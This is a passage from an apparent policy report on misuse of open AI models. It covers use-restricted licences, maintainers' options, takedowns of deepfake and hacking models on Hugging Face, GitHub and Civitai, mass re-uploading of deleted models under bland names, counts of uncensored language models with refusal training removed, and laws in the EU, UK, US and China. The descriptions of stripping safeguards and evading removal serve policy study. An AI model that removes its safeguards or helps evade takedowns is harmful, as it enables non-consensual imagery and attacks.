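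The figure of 35.5 per cent depends heavily on which licence compatibility rules are used. Under two older sets of rules, written mainly for ordinary software, only 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of the same links had violations. Jewitt and colleagues got a higher figure because they counted a project as breaking an AI licence if it failed to pass on the terms. This is debatable when a program only fetches a model from Hugging Face by name, because the program's own licence may cover only its code, and the weights stay on a page that still shows the original terms. But a beginner who copies the program will probably never see that page or learn of the restriction, even if nobody has broken the law.

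Adapted models contain or depend on the original weights, so changing their licence is harder to defend. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people build new models from existing ones. It concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

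People who break a model's terms of use have had little to fear from its developer. As of December 2024, no model developer had gone to court to enforce its terms, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). Some had suspended users' accounts, but that does not stop someone running a model at home. The licences of widely used open image models appeared to forbid non-consensual sexual images, and many people were making them openly, but no developer sued. San Francisco's city attorney eventually sued the owners of websites for making such images.

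Cost is one obstacle, though Henderson and Lemley point out that large companies can afford lawyers. They think the bigger problem is that the developer may own nothing to license. A licence of this kind gets its force from copyright, because someone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy. If courts decide that copyright does not protect model weights because they are a functional product, nobody needs that permission. The developer could still claim breach of contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, not someone who got the model from a third party. Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws that ban specific harmful uses.

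A developer also has to discover the violation. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, write that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". A scanner can find a model's name in a public program, but it can't detect whether someone is using the program to harass people.

A licence can still give a hosting site grounds to remove a model. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, and its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. This is a rare example of anyone acting on such terms, but an awkward one for supporters of these licences, because it concerned a politician and the source of the request is unclear. For an ordinary hobbyist, a use-restricted licence is mostly a public statement. It is easy to attach, and honest users may follow it if they see it.

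### What a volunteer maintainer can do

The people who run a small project, its *maintainers*, can discourage harm in other ways. These differ in how much effort they take and how easily someone who copies the project can undo them.

| Means | Cost to the maintainer | What someone who copies the project can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help | Almost none, and it may save time | Can offer help, if they know enough |
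| Moderating the chat | Some hours every week, and arguments | Can open another chat without rules |
| Safe default settings | Some programming, and complaints | Can change them, but has to bother |
| Withholding a feature | Fewer users, and less enjoyable work | Has to build the feature first |
| Leaving the project | The project, its company and any say in its rules | Keeps everything already published |

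Of these practices, refusing to give technical help achieves the most for the least effort. Maintainers don't need anyone's permission to refuse, and refusing is compatible with any licence, because the right to use a program does not include a right to the maintainer's help. Refusal works best when the software is hard to use. It has probably become less effective since 2022, because people whom moderators turn away can now take technical questions to a chatbot, possibly without having to say what the video is for.

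Moderation takes more work, but it also affects people who never ask for anything forbidden. A newcomer who sees a ban learns what the group will not accept. Some forums that Liu and colleagues studied already use bots to ask anyone who posts an AI picture for the prompt. A moderator could have the same bot ask whether any real person in the picture had agreed to it. This would catch few liars, but it would remind careless users to consider consent when they post. Widder and colleagues similarly suggest that projects teach users how victims are affected, since members worried that people who never came to the chat might not have considered this.

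Safe defaults reach those people too. A default can do good even if it doesn't stop anyone determined. The deepfake project's members judged watermarks by whether a determined person could remove them, a test that watermarks fail. But suppose 1,000 people make joke videos of politicians, and 900 leave the watermark on. Viewers who later see one of those 900 out of context have a way to tell that it is fake, and the other 100 videos are no worse than before. A fork would also inherit the watermark unless its maintainers removed it.

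Withholding a feature or a model is stronger because nobody can copy code that does not exist or a model that its maker never uploads. In the deepfake project, the leaders were working to make the results more realistic and the program easier to use. Several members were nonetheless reassured that the results were not very realistic and took effort to produce, and one wrongly thought the developers kept the program difficult on purpose to discourage people with bad intentions. The leaders could have chosen not to make the improvements without changing the licence, adding a filter or policing anyone's computer. But they would have given up the part of the work they most enjoyed, and honest users would have had a worse program.

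AI coding agents probably weaken both defaults and withheld features as safeguards. In 2022, a person who couldn't program had to find someone else's fork or give up. Now they can ask an agent to change a setting or write the missing part, although the agent may refuse or do it badly. It is still worth withholding a feature that takes months of expert work or a great deal of computing power to build, but there is little point in arguing over one that an agent can write in an afternoon.

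Leaving a project requires the most sacrifice and is often the least effective option. In the earlier example of a tool that takes twenty steps, one person's departure delayed it by a month. The departure of the only maintainer who understands an important part could delay a project much longer, and several maintainers leaving together could end it. But someone who leaves gives up the power to ban people and reject changes, perhaps to colleagues who care less about misuse. A maintainer who objects to one feature can usually do more by staying, refusing to build it and publicly explaining why. Leaving makes more sense when the harmful use is the project's main purpose, because then fixing any bug helps the people the maintainer is worried about.

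## Whether removing models from hosting sites reduces their availability

Volunteers who run a project can refuse to help someone, but they can't delete files from a hosting site they don't own. The company that owns the site can delete a model's page in seconds. People who request removals assume that deleting a model makes it harder to get. Several years of removals at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai provide some evidence on whether this is true.

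### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, let the company remove anything that concerned it but set few rules about what users could upload. A year later, a dispute arose over GPT-4chan, a model trained on a hate-filled message board. Anyone could download the model with one click or try it on the site until staff blocked it.

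That August, Hugging Face published a content policy that set guidelines for comments but only asked for feedback on models. In June 2023 it replaced this with a list of forbidden content that also covered models. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value and promises that the company will step into disputes between users "only when necessary". The current text is from April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, shows no change between May and October 2026. The policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, all sexual content involving minors, and anything designed to break into computers. The company can delete a model, suspend its owner's account or "unrank" the model, which presumably makes it harder to find.

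These rules already cover most of what critics complain about, but Hugging Face enforces them mainly when someone reports a model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that the company does nothing in advance to stop people from publishing uncensored models. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* help page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. That suits a complaint about a broken file, but a woman who reports a model built to generate nude images of her would have to draw public attention to it.

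Journalists have found many of the violations of hosting sites' rules. In 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting thousands of models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that they were still there more than a week later. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the company had since removed some of the models, though most of the uploaders still had accounts. One user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The adapters plainly broke the site's rules. Hugging Face did not respond before the article appeared.

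Hugging Face has been just as inconsistent about models for hacking. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that lacked refusal training and whose name advertised it for attacks. Another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, with a name that does not mention attacks, stayed up. So did models that other people marketed for offensive hacking, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

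Gorwa and Veale suggest that a site can judge a model by its maker's intent, by misuse that has already happened, or by what the model could do. Intent is the easiest to check because the title and description often reveal it, which might explain why names matter so much. But a site that relies on names gives uploaders a reason to choose blander ones, and a criminal can do as much with a model called "unrestricted" as with the same model labelled for attacks.

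Hugging Face has much more control over the apps it runs on its own servers than over copies of models kept elsewhere. It can close an app so that people can no longer use it there, and it could check each picture before anyone sees it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of image-editing apps on the site in mid-2026, found signs of such checks in only 3 per cent of the apps. Of the requests monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

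Nvidia may soon make Hugging Face's moderation decisions. It expects to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In late October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The next day, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reported that a years-long investigation of Nvidia's wider business practices was also continuing. The inquiry into the deal is about competition, so it probably won't settle how Nvidia would moderate the site, though Nvidia could easily afford more moderators.

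### Exploit code and deepfakes on GitHub

GitHub had to deal with dangerous code long before it hosted AI models. After a software company fixes a flaw, security researchers often publish code that exploits it so that others can check whether their systems are still exposed. GitHub hosts a widely used testing toolkit that includes the exploits behind WannaCry, a global ransomware attack.

In 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Hacking groups were already using the flaws. The removal angered many security researchers, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a rule against malware that supports ongoing attacks, consulted its users, and adopted a narrower one aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Gorwa and Veale describe this as a way to make the code harder to download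 without banning it. GitHub had similarly put the deepfake project's page behind a login, which still let anyone willing to open an account get the program.

GitHub has also reversed a removal. In October 2020 it took down a program for downloading YouTube videos because the American recording industry demanded it. GitHub restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers against similar demands. Most hobbyists who upload models have no such help. A Hugging Face user who disagrees with a removal can email the company or go to an outside dispute body.

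Different sites also make different decisions about similar material. Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, but when GitHub received a similar demand from China in 2021, it apparently refused to remove the programs worldwide. GitHub also hosts projects that depend on models other sites forbid. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 1,102 GitHub projects that used image models advertised by their makers for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Some were research projects and others were adult chat programs.

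### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai used to allow models of real people but "strictly prohibited" portraying them in a sexual or suggestive context, according to Hawkins and colleagues. A model of an actress was allowed under this rule until someone asked it for a sexual image, often at home, where Civitai could not see the request. The site did report blocking 400 attempts to upload models built to produce child abuse images.

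Payment companies forced Civitai to broaden its bans. The site sold a currency that users spent on generating images, so it needed to take card payments. In April 2025, it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, which cut the site off from 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

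That same week Civitai announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people, including harmless ones. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), calls this a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. The site also cited new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July a smaller site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary.

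The payment companies got results within weeks because a site can't run for long without income, however easily it ignores critics. But they were mainly protecting their own reputations, and the ban they obtained was so crude that it covered models of Vladimir Putin that people might have used for satire. The pressure works only on sites that depend on card payments for this kind of material, and many of the deleted models soon reappeared on a site that had not changed its rules.

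### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of volunteers then organised on Discord to save the models, and that some shared software for moving them in batches. By July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website listed the original names and linked to the new copies.

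404 Media's count is the closest anyone has come to a before-and-after measurement, and it supports both sides. About one in ten of the removed models had reappeared on Hugging Face, and the rest had no known copy there. But 404 Media counted only copies on that site that it could find through one index. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic also point out that the ban could not undo earlier downloads. The volunteers had reason to save the most popular models first, and if they did, the tenth that reappeared could account for most of the use.

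Hugging Face could have found the copies by comparing its files' hashes with those of the deleted models. Renaming a file does not change its hash. Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet of the deleted models' hashes, and the volunteers' website let users search by hash. A reporter used both to find the copies. Hugging Face did not reply when 404 Media asked about its plans. The copies survived at least partly because Hugging Face did nothing, so they are poor evidence that removal can't work.

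To study the wider spread of such models, Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 image models from eight sites up to May 2026, all with descriptions that advertised something the sites prohibit or restrict. This definition is broad, as three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude pictures, many of which would be legal. The collection also included 935 models for imitating real people and 1,105 for depicting minors sexually. Because the search relied on keywords, it would have missed files with uninformative names, such as "Test model".

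The sites themselves had mirrored 41 per cent of the models from one another. One of the eight sites is an archive that publishes no content rules and mostly links to files on other sites. A large batch of Civitai's models appeared there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. Of the models listed in the archive, 12 per cent were still available after the original site had banned them.

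*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a 4chan board where people request and share fake sexual pictures. Members shared nearly all their sexual models through one archive, and 63 per cent of those had disappeared from their original site at least once. The study concludes that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

Neither percentage measures how often removal fails, because both studies started with models that people could still download. Suppose a site deletes 1,000 models and 900 vanish. The other 100 survive in an archive, and forum members share them along with 60 models that nobody ever deleted. A researcher who studies the forum will find that 63 per cent of the shared models had survived a deletion, although only 10 per cent of the deleted models survived. To learn the failure rate, the researcher would have to start with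 the 1,000 deleted models and look for each one.

### Who copies uncensored language models

The fullest count of copies covers language models without refusal training. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms and checking everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies (about 2.4 per original), 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

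At least 1,055 people or groups had made the originals, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 4,205 of the 8,164 copies, or 52 per cent. The largest is a team that takes public requests and converts models semi-automatically. Another is a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, only 364 of which the study counted as uncensored copies. Most repackagers had no visible arrangement with the people whose models they copied.

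A site that wanted to remove these models could start in several places:

| What the site deletes | Repositories deleted | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| One prolific producer's originals | 192 | About 1,800 copies of those models by other people |
| Every copy by the three largest repackagers | 4,205 | 3,959 copies by others, and all 3,471 originals |
| Every original and copy in the study | 11,635 | Merged models, and copies on other sites and private disks |

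Deleting the producer's 192 originals would remove less than a tenth of the repositories that hold those models. Deleting the three repackagers' copies would remove about half of all the copies, but would leave far fewer than half of the models without a copy. A user needs only one copy, and those 192 models have about nine each. If every copy had a 52 per cent chance of coming from one of the three accounts, a model with nine copies would have less than a 1 in 300 chance of losing them all. Even then, the original would remain, and someone else could convert it again. The recipe student converted his own model in an evening.

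Replacing the three repackagers would still take work. The others made 3,959 copies in about 26 months and would have to double their output to make up for the loss. They might not do so, or a newcomer might automate the job within a week. The study's data can't establish which would happen, but a later event makes a test possible. The second-largest repackager, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says the models persist in other people's copies but gives no count. Anyone with a list of the 936 could check how many still have an equivalent copy and whether total downloads fell.

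The totals are uncertain because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. If 5 per cent of the originals and copies don't belong on the list, a site that deleted everything on it would wrongly remove about 580 repositories. The study also counts repositories rather than distinct models, so one model in two file formats counts twice.

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by a different method. They did check their list, testing 84 models at random and finding that all were uncensored. Their total is not comparable, since it includes models that never had refusal training. They also found that a third of the models had spread to five other hosting sites. 10a Labs searched none of those sites, so the real number of surviving copies is probably higher than the table shows.

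### Why ease of installation mattered more than uploads

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used an uncensored model, recommended one or chose one by default. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. GPT-5 classified 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

The malicious group includes tools for hacking and fraud, but also applications for any content that specifically exploits the lack of guardrails. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. Most of the applications seem to have few users. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", an average of seven each.

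The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth sped up in mid-2025, before the supply of original uncensored models jumped in November, so the larger supply did not cause most of the rise. Production of original models went from about 89 a month to about 338 when a new tool made it much easier to remove refusal training.

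The growth in applications coincided with improvements to Ollama, a popular program for running models locally that has its own online catalogue. A developer who finds an original model on Hugging Face may have to download a large file, compress it, and set up software to run it. With Ollama, the developer types one command containing the model's name, and the program downloads a compressed copy and runs it. The application's code can use the same name, so everyone who installs the application gets the model just as easily. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43 per cent of the applications, compared with 14 per cent for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

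One family of uncensored models was used in 499 of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue offered it by default. Models from the producer with 192 originals and 1,800 copies were used in only 109. If developers already have a model that works and is easy to install, thousands of new uploads may hardly change what they use.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because coding agents were also making it easier to write applications of every kind in 2025, and 10a Labs did not count ordinary AI applications for comparison. The number of applications also does not reliably indicate the number of users. The 109 applications had 4,264 stars in total, more than the applications of any other identified model family.

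If ease of installation does drive use, a catalogue that stopped offering an uncensored model could reduce use more than a site that deleted hundreds of rarely used pages. Developers of the 499 existing applications could point them to another copy by changing a line or two of code, but a beginner building a new application would have to find a file, choose a version and get it running.

### What removal is for

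People who argue about whether removal works often have different aims in mind. A site's operators may remove a model to make it unavailable, to make it harder for casual users to get, or to show members what they won't accept. Removal can achieve one of these aims but not another, so each needs its own before-and-after study.

| Aim | What to measure before and after a removal | What success would look like |
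|---|---|---|
| End availability | Whether a working copy exists on any site or archive | Most of the deleted models have no copy six months later |
| Add effort for casual users | New downloads of all known copies together | Total downloads fall and stay low |
| Set a norm | New uploads of the same kind on all sites, and what members think is acceptable | Fewer people make such models, even where they could still post them |

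To study whether removing models reduces their availability, researchers would need the site's list of those models before it deleted them. They would look for copies of each model at the start, then a week, a month and six months after the deletion. They would also track similar models that the site left alone, for comparison, because owners sometimes delete their own models. Matching hashes would miss repackaged copies, so researchers would also have to compare names, descriptions and sometimes the weights.

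How quickly a site deletes a model probably makes a large difference. Suppose 20 people download a model each day, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of posting it somewhere else. The chance that another copy is already public is about 10 per cent after one day, 50 per cent after a week and 95 per cent after a month. Civitai announced its ban in advance and gave uploaders a short time to access their models before deleting them. This was fair to people who might have lost the only copy of their work, but it also gave the archivists time to make copies. A site has no good reason to give notice before deleting a model built to produce child abuse images.

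Removing a model from hosting sites can reduce its use even if copies remain available elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a month look for a model that generates pictures of a certain actress. After Hugging Face and Civitai delete it, 900 of them give up and 100 find it in an archive, so 90 per cent fewer people get it. But if those who gave up would have made 10 pictures each, and those who found it make 100 each, the number of pictures falls by only about 47 per cent, from 19,000 to 10,000. A study should therefore try to measure harm as well as downloads, perhaps through victims' reports.

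A hosting site could run a good experiment on whether removing models reduces their availability, without leaving anything up longer than it otherwise would. When moderators have more reports than they can handle in a week, they could deal with the most serious first and choose the order of the rest at random. Researchers would then compare total downloads, including those from other sites, for models removed early and models still waiting. Because the order was random, a difference in downloads would be good evidence of the effect of removal.

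Casual users may switch to another tool instead of giving up. *From Celebrities to Anyone* examined 24,105 fake sexual pictures and videos from the 4chan board and estimated that 56 per cent showed non-celebrities. Few of those people would have had a model made of them. Current programs can work from a single photograph, and some websites charge as little as six cents a picture. Deleting models of named people therefore protects celebrities much more than a student whose classmate has one photo of her. To protect the student, sites would have to act on general models for undressing people and the apps that run them.

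Norms are the hardest to study, because a person may stop uploading for several reasons. Researchers could count how many new celebrity models appeared each month on all the major sites before and after Civitai's May 2025 ban. A large fall in the total would be some evidence that norms had changed, but some makers may have stopped only because they lost their audience or income. Interviews could help separate these reasons. Researchers could also ask new members of Civitai and of a site without a ban which models they think are acceptable to publish, and repeat the survey after the rules change.

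A ban might not persuade people if they think the site adopted it only for money. Civitai told its users that payment companies required the change, and hundreds of them responded by helping to save the models. Newcomers who never saw the old rules may react differently, since a site without models of real people is normal to them.

Uploaders probably learn very little about what is acceptable from inconsistent removals. Researchers could follow people whose models a site has deleted and record whether they stop uploading, move to another site, or post something similar under a new name. The uploader whose GLM-5.3 model Hugging Face removed in October still had several other models on the site in November, and had updated one of them in the previous few days.

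## What the law asks of hobbyists, small projects and hosting sites

A hosting site can change its own rules at any time, or use them to remove one hacking model while leaving a similar one online. Critics of inconsistent removals want legislation because sites can't opt out of it. Others fear that a law broad enough to cover harmful uploads would also burden thousands of people who publish harmless ones.

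The recipe student makes a good test of that fear. Suppose he moves up to a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on a much larger collection of recipes, and publishes it on Hugging Face with help from a chat server. These are the main duties that apply in late 2026:

| | The student | The hosting site | The chat group that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | None as a model provider | Let people report illegal content, and act on valid reports | None for members; the chat company has a host's duties |
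| UK | None specific to AI | Assess the risk of illegal content and reduce it | The site's duties, if the group runs its own forum |
| US | None specific to AI at federal level | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | None for members |
| China | Few for a bare file; more if he offers the public a service | Check users' identities, label AI content, remove banned material | The group's creator has to manage what members post |

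The student has very few legal obligations anywhere. If he instead published a model for making fake nude images of his classmates, he could face criminal charges in some places and no clear penalty in others.

### One third of the original training compute

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on models. The *provider* of a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that a provider can be an individual, can give the model away, and can put it on the market by offering a download. The rules therefore seem to cover even a sixteen-year-old who shares such a model on Hugging Face.

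But the definition covers only people who supply a model "in the course of a commercial activity", which a hobby upload probably isn't. It would be more likely to cover a student who charged subscribers for early copies. People who only modify a model have a clearer defence because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

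A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the program works out the corrections. If the original developer trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the student adds 10 million tokens of recipes, the sums are:

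| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One third of that | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| The student's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 10 million | 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The student would need 500,000 times as much computing to reach the line. If his borrowed chip performs 20 trillion useful operations a second, his training takes less than seven hours, and reaching the line would take about 380 years. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing than the formula predicts, because the program doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

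He may not know how much computing the original developer used. If he can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes one third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. He is still about 70,000 times below that. Freshfields adds that when several people develop a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the project. A volunteer who organised a very large joint training run would therefore be more likely to face legal obligations than the people who donated computing time.

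The original developer can't use the one-third rule to escape its duties. The Commission treats everything a company does to its model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training by that company doesn't start a new count.

The rule is easy to apply and exempts nearly every hobbyist. But it measures how much computing a change took, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Someone can remove a model's refusal training, or teach an image model one woman's face, with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The rule exempts those people as well as the recipe student, so any law meant to stop them has to use a different test.

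### What the open-source exemptions leave in place

The AI Act also partly exempts companies that release base models under a free and open licence and make the weights public. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators and customers could otherwise demand, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

The conditions for the exemption are strict. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions. Meta's Llama 3 licence would probably fail because it excludes the largest companies. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, or by collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data collection is strictly for security and brings no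 commercial gain. The rule on personal data could discourage gating, because a company that asks downloaders who they are may have to show that it isn't collecting their details for marketing.

Models with *systemic risk* get no exemption, however open they are. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and then assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as the model is in use. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the figure implies, but not that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to leave out. This rule is sensible for open weights because users can remove many of the safeguards.

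Defenders of open sharing worry that a fixed threshold will eventually catch laptop models as they improve. The EU has partly allowed for this. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will change over time. The Commission can also change the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly one-fifteenth of the current threshold.

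A separate exemption covers finished AI *systems*, such as an app with a model inside it, when their makers release them under open licences, unless the Act classes the systems as high-risk or bans them. If a hospital builds a student's free data-cleaning program into a high-risk system, the student doesn't have to sign an agreement to help the hospital comply. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keep that protection for free tools and components but withhold it from general-purpose models.

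The EU's new Product Liability Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective software. If a company puts a hobbyist's unsafe file into a product it sells, an injured customer can claim against the company. This gives the company a reason to check the file, which it is much better placed to do than the hobbyist.

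### Europe's ban on undressing systems

The same 2026 amendments added two bans that apply much more directly to amateurs' work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) forbids anyone to put on the market an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or one that makes child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

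A system breaks the rule if it is intended to make such images, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable safeguards to prevent them. An app advertised for undressing people is therefore illegal whatever its terms of service say. So is a general picture editor that reliably undresses people on request and has no filter. The rule doesn't cover cartoons, images made with consent or images that reveal no intimate parts.

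The amended Act exempts a general system if people can produce the forbidden images only after "significant technical modification", and the hardest cases for open models depend on that phrase. Retraining a model for a week to remove its filters would probably count. Loading a 60-megabyte adapter from a website takes a beginner two clicks, although training it may have taken someone else real skill. The developer of the general model is safe if regulators consider the skill needed to train the adapter, but if they consider only the effort of loading it, the developer may have to design the model so that common adapters don't work, which nobody can yet do reliably.

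Regulators also have to decide what legal duties the maker of the adapter has. The bans cover AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one part of a system. A system also needs something like a user interface. An undressing app that runs on Hugging Face's servers is clearly an AI system, but an adapter file for generating images of one actress may not be, even though most celebrity models are adapters.

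People who use such systems can also break the AI Act, but only if they intend to make the forbidden images, so someone who uses a poorly guarded model for ordinary pictures is protected. The Act's definition of a user also excludes personal, non-professional activity. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home doesn't break the Act, and his victim has to rely on national criminal law. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce and publish such images.

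The regulation makes some allowance for developers who can't update what they have released. When users find a way around the safeguards, the provider must respond reasonably given how it distributed the system, and the regulation cites open-source release as an example of a distribution method.

It also permits legitimate safety testing for child abuse images where national law provides a defence. In the United States such testing is still a crime. Kale and colleagues point out that American hotlines may hold abuse material but may not test models for it, while police may run such tests but often lack the money or expertise.

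### British and American laws on images and tools

Britain has concentrated on criminal offences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In forums where members take requests, a person who posts a classmate's photograph and asks for a fake therefore commits an offence even if someone abroad makes the image.

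The British government also targeted the models themselves. In February 2025 it introduced a Crime and Policing Bill with a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In January 2026 ministers said they would use the same bill to ban tools designed for nudification. The possession offence covers models on private disks, which hosting sites cannot delete, but police must still find those disks to enforce it.

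The main American law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, covers images, not models. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, sites that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

If someone publishes an adapter trained to depict a particular student, with sexual sample pictures on its page, the student can use the Act to have the pictures removed within two days. The Act doesn't cover the adapter itself because it isn't a picture, so the site can leave it up, and anyone who downloads it can make many more.

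Some American states have gone further. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This could cover the adapter's maker, but the word "sole" gives him an obvious defence if the adapter can also make ordinary portraits. California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, lets victims sue people who knowingly help run a service that makes sexual deepfakes. It is better suited to websites that charge for pictures than to a hobbyist with a free download page.

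### What hosts and chat groups have to do

In the EU, the Digital Services Act covers anyone who stores content for users. A host isn't liable for an illegal file it doesn't know about, but it risks liability if it knows about the file and doesn't act quickly. It must give people a way to report illegal files and give uploaders reasons when it removes their content. The Act bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users upload. Hugging Face therefore has a strong reason to act on a good report about an illegal model, but it can wait until somebody sends one.

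Britain's Online Safety Act requires more initiative from services where users share content with one another. They must assess how likely illegal material is to appear and take proportionate steps against it. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act's definition of content includes data of any kind, so it can plausibly cover model files as well as pictures.

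Small services aren't exempt. If the student's helpers meet on Discord, these duties fall on Discord. If one of them runs a forum on a rented server, that volunteer has to write the risk assessment, keep it up to date and handle complaints. A large company can absorb twenty hours of paperwork a year, but that much work might persuade a volunteer to close a forum with 300 members. Several small British forums announced closures before the duties began in March 2025. This paperwork is the clearest burden current law places on harmless learning communities, and it has little to do with AI.

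American law generally protects sites from lawsuits over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law. According to Kale and colleagues, hosting companies and AI developers, including individuals who build AI, must report child sexual abuse material. A hobbyist who finds such material in a downloaded dataset should therefore report it, not just delete it.

China controls users' identities much more tightly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to organisations and individuals that offer a service to the public in mainland China, but not to research that isn't offered to the public. The rules are hard to apply to a file of weights, but if the student offered his recipe model through a public chat page, he would have to keep it from producing banned content and deal with complaints. Rules in force from September 2025 would also require him to label what it generates. Some services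 have to pass a security assessment before they launch.

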